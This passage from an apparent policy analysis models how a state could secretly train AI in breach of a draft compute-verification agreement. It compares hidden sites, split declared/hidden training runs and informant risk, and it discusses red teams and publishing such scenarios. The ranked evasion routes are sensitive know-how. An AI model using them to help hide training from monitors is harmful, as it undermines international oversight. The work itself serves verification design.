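| Route | Hidden chips (modelled) | Hardware cost (modelled) | Time after signing (modelled) | People (assumed) | Chance of exposure (from assumptions) |
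|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden site | 1,000 | $50 million | 4 months | 60 | 20% |
| 34 small sites | 544 | $31 million | 24 months | 108 | 69% |
| Misused declared site | None | None | 4 months | 60 | 91% |
| Run split between declared and hidden sites | 50 | $2.5 million | 4 months | 60 | 83% |
| Secret research, then a smaller hidden site | 333 | $17 million | 16 months | 90 | 37% |

The split run comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to its scores. The attempts take most of the computing power and look much like ordinary use. A developer could run the attempts on declared chips, with 95 per cent of its computing power, and calculate the adjustments on hidden chips with the other 5 per cent. But it would have to keep sending new versions of the model to the declared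 site, despite limits on data traffic and devices that record that traffic.

The last route assumes a year of secret research cuts the compute needed to a third. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than earlier secret programmes. In this example, the extra researchers and year add more risk than the smaller site removes.

### Step 4: find the cheater's best route

Misusing a declared site is the cheapest option, but $50 million is trivial for a large state. The risk of exposure matters far more, so the cheater chooses one hidden site.

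If the state started the run on the day the agreement took effect, it would finish on day 117, three days before its register was due. Scher and colleagues want authorities to locate clusters above 1,000 H100s by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but in this scenario those authorities work for the state that is cheating. Counting the country's chips would not help much either, because a 1 per cent error in a national stock of a million would be 10,000 chips, ten times the number at this site.

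### Step 5: change a rule and score again

The memory limit, the one rule MIRI has already changed, raises the number of small sites from 34 to about 170. If each site still needs two people, the total staff rises from 108 to 380.

Two other changes might make a single hidden site easier to detect. The first is to let either Council member order an inspection alone. This could turn weak leads into proof, so the example doubles every risk from people and sites. The second is to pay whistleblowers, whom the draft already protects and offers asylum. Suppose that payments raised the yearly risk posed by each person from 0.2 to 1 per cent.

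| Rule | Exposure with small sites (from assumptions) | Exposure with one hidden site (from assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 69% | 20% |
| Memory limit | 99% | 20% |
| Inspection on one member's demand | 90% | 36% |
| Payments to informants | 98% | 58% |

The memory limit nearly eliminates the small-site route but does not affect the best route. It is still useful against a company or criminal group that cannot hide a whole data centre from its own government.

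The 58 per cent estimate is too optimistic because the cheater would react to the payments. It could cut the team to 20 and leave more of the work to AI systems, accepting a greater chance that the project fails. Its risk of exposure would then be 28 per cent.

### Step 6: find the assumption that matters most

If the yearly risk from each person rises from 0.05 to 1 per cent, the result for the hidden site rises from 10 to 58 per cent. If the yearly risk of finding the site rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the result rises from 16 to 36 per cent. The share of violations that instruments catch matters little unless it is below about 7 per cent, in which case misusing a declared site becomes the best way to evade the agreement. The share could be that low before the tools are ready, so the draft requires chips to stay switched off, under inspection, when nobody can verify their use.

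The definition of a significant violation matters most. The next table keeps the run at 117 days and assumes that larger projects need more people and are easier to find.

| Significant violation | Chips (modelled) | People (assumed) | Yearly chance of finding the site (assumed) | Chance of exposure (from assumptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 100 | 20 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1,000 | 60 | 5% | 20% |
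| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10,000 | 200 | 30% | 63% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 100,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 99% |

These four sizes span the limits in published proposals. The same monitoring is nearly useless at one end of the range and nearly certain to work at the other, so research on how much compute a dangerous model needs would improve the analysis more than better satellites would.

A cheater willing to work more slowly could face a lower risk of detection than the table suggests. With 1,600 chips it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in two years. If that took 70 people and the site had a 7 per cent chance of discovery each year, the total risk would be 47 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Analysts therefore have to look for the speed, as well as the route, that works best for the cheater.

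### Step 7: apply a decision rule

A government could accept the monitoring if the chance of exposing the cheater before the run ends exceeds (G − C)/(G + L), even when the cheater has adapted and takes the best route left. This is the deterrence condition given earlier, where G is the gain from cheating, C the cost of hiding and L the penalty. If the chance is too low, negotiators change a rule and return to step 3. If no rule that both sides would accept raises the chance enough, the government has to weigh an agreement that may not deter this cheater against no agreement.

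In the earlier examples, deterring a violation took a 23 per cent chance of detection when the gain was modest and the penalty heavy, and 93 per cent when the gain was huge and the penalty light. The agreement as drafted gives a 20 per cent chance, which is too low in both cases. Paying informants would raise it to 28 per cent, and allowing inspections at any one member's demand would raise it to 36 per cent. Either change alone would be enough in the first case, but no single change to the rules comes close to 93 per cent.

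The penalty is also uncertain. The draft allows members to respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A nuclear-armed state may doubt that anyone would bomb its data centres, so analysts should not assume that L is very large just because the text permits strikes.

### Step 8: repeat the analysis before it expires

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The table compares the recent rate of improvement with the slower rate Rahman assumes under a strict treaty.

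| | Threefold a year (measured trend) | 50 per cent a year (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until half the compute is enough | 8 months | 21 months |
| Time until a tenth is enough | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Compute needed after three years | 1/27 | 1/3.4 |

If a significant violation takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at signing, the risk of a hidden site being detected falls from 63 to 20 per cent by the time a tenth of that compute is enough. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, which may be often enough if the research ban works but is far too infrequent if it doesn't. It would be safer to repeat the analysis each time the compute needed has halved.

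Some events should trigger an extra round. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. After five years at that rate, a 1-megawatt building could do work that now takes about 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten's "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a measure stops working, is a useful way to organise these reviews. Analysts could estimate this point for each measure and check how close the falling compute requirement has come to it.

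*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters if a memory limit is no longer enough. This would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can tighten such limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A cheater on the Council could therefore block a tighter limit that its own secret research had made necessary.

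### Who should do the analysis?

The people who know enough to judge an evasion scenario often have a stake in the answer. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, encouraged Latter's work on decoupling. Livermore and the other weapons laboratories later did much of the research on how well decoupling would work. They understood explosions better than anyone else, but a ban would have ended the tests their weapons work depended on.

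Their interest in the outcome did not make the theory wrong, but only measurements brought the early predictions down. Project Vela, the Pentagon programme behind much of this research, also paid for seismology at universities, which gave governments experts outside the laboratories.

Drafters of an agreement have the opposite bias. MIRI concluded that, with all its proposed countermeasures in place, a cheater was "highly unlikely" to keep a network of small sites secret. The example supports that conclusion for 170 sites, but a state could build one larger site instead. To its credit, MIRI published Rahman's finding that its draft had a gap. Intelligence agencies have better evidence than either group, but they may overstate a danger to avoid blame for missing it, and outsiders cannot check their work.

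The Group of Scientific Experts shows how rivals can share part of the task. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War took part. They ran large trials of the system in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and their work became the basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 test ban treaty. The group concentrated on what seismometers could detect and left governments to decide whether that was good enough. This division of labor helped the group keep working through years when no treaty was in sight.

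A similar group for AI could measure how well power meters detect training, the smallest data centre that satellites can recognise, and how often a rerun fails to match the original even when no one has cheated. American and Chinese engineers could agree on those figures even if they disagreed about each other's intentions. The group could start within the two countries' dialogue on AI, which IFP, an American think tank, recommends using to prepare verification measures.

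Panda and McKeon proposed an expert verification exchange in September 2026 to bring nuclear and AI specialists together. They argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and that AI researchers could learn from people who have turned technical methods into treaties and lasting institutions. Nuclear specialists could also show AI researchers how inspectors and hosts behave in practice. They would be less help with quantitative estimates, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the number of parts needed for a missile does not.

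Neither kind of group replaces a team whose job is to break the system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to control the test plan and be required to publish failures as well as successes. Amodo develops verification tools itself, so under this proposal its own products' failures could be made public. A sensible arrangement would let the red team invent the evasion routes and a separate group score them. The drafters could respond to both groups but would not make the final decision.

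### Publishing the scenarios or keeping them secret

Publishing an evasion scenario may help a cheater. In 1945 the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists used it to learn which methods of separating uranium might work and which problems they would have to solve. A ranked list of evasion routes could likewise show a cheater which routes to avoid.

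However, a large state can pay its own experts to produce such a list, so secrecy mainly keeps it from smaller groups, legislators and independent scientists who might find mistakes. Rahman published the simulator and its code, so anyone can test other assumptions. By contrast, the Senate's full study of cheating under the INF Treaty stayed classified, so outsiders could not check it for missing routes.

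The case for secrecy is stronger when a scenario would help a company or criminal group. Rahman's cheapest violation costs $1.6 million, which many of them could afford. Security researchers face a similar problem, and often give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Analysts of AI agreements could likewise wait to publish a scenario when a simple rule change would close the gap.

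Governments should publish the method, the main evasion routes and the range of assumed values, so that others can challenge them. Governments have good reason to keep secret what a particular satellite can see, where they have informants and which sites they suspect. Those facts would help a cheater choose a building or identify an informant, and outsiders can check the reasoning without them.
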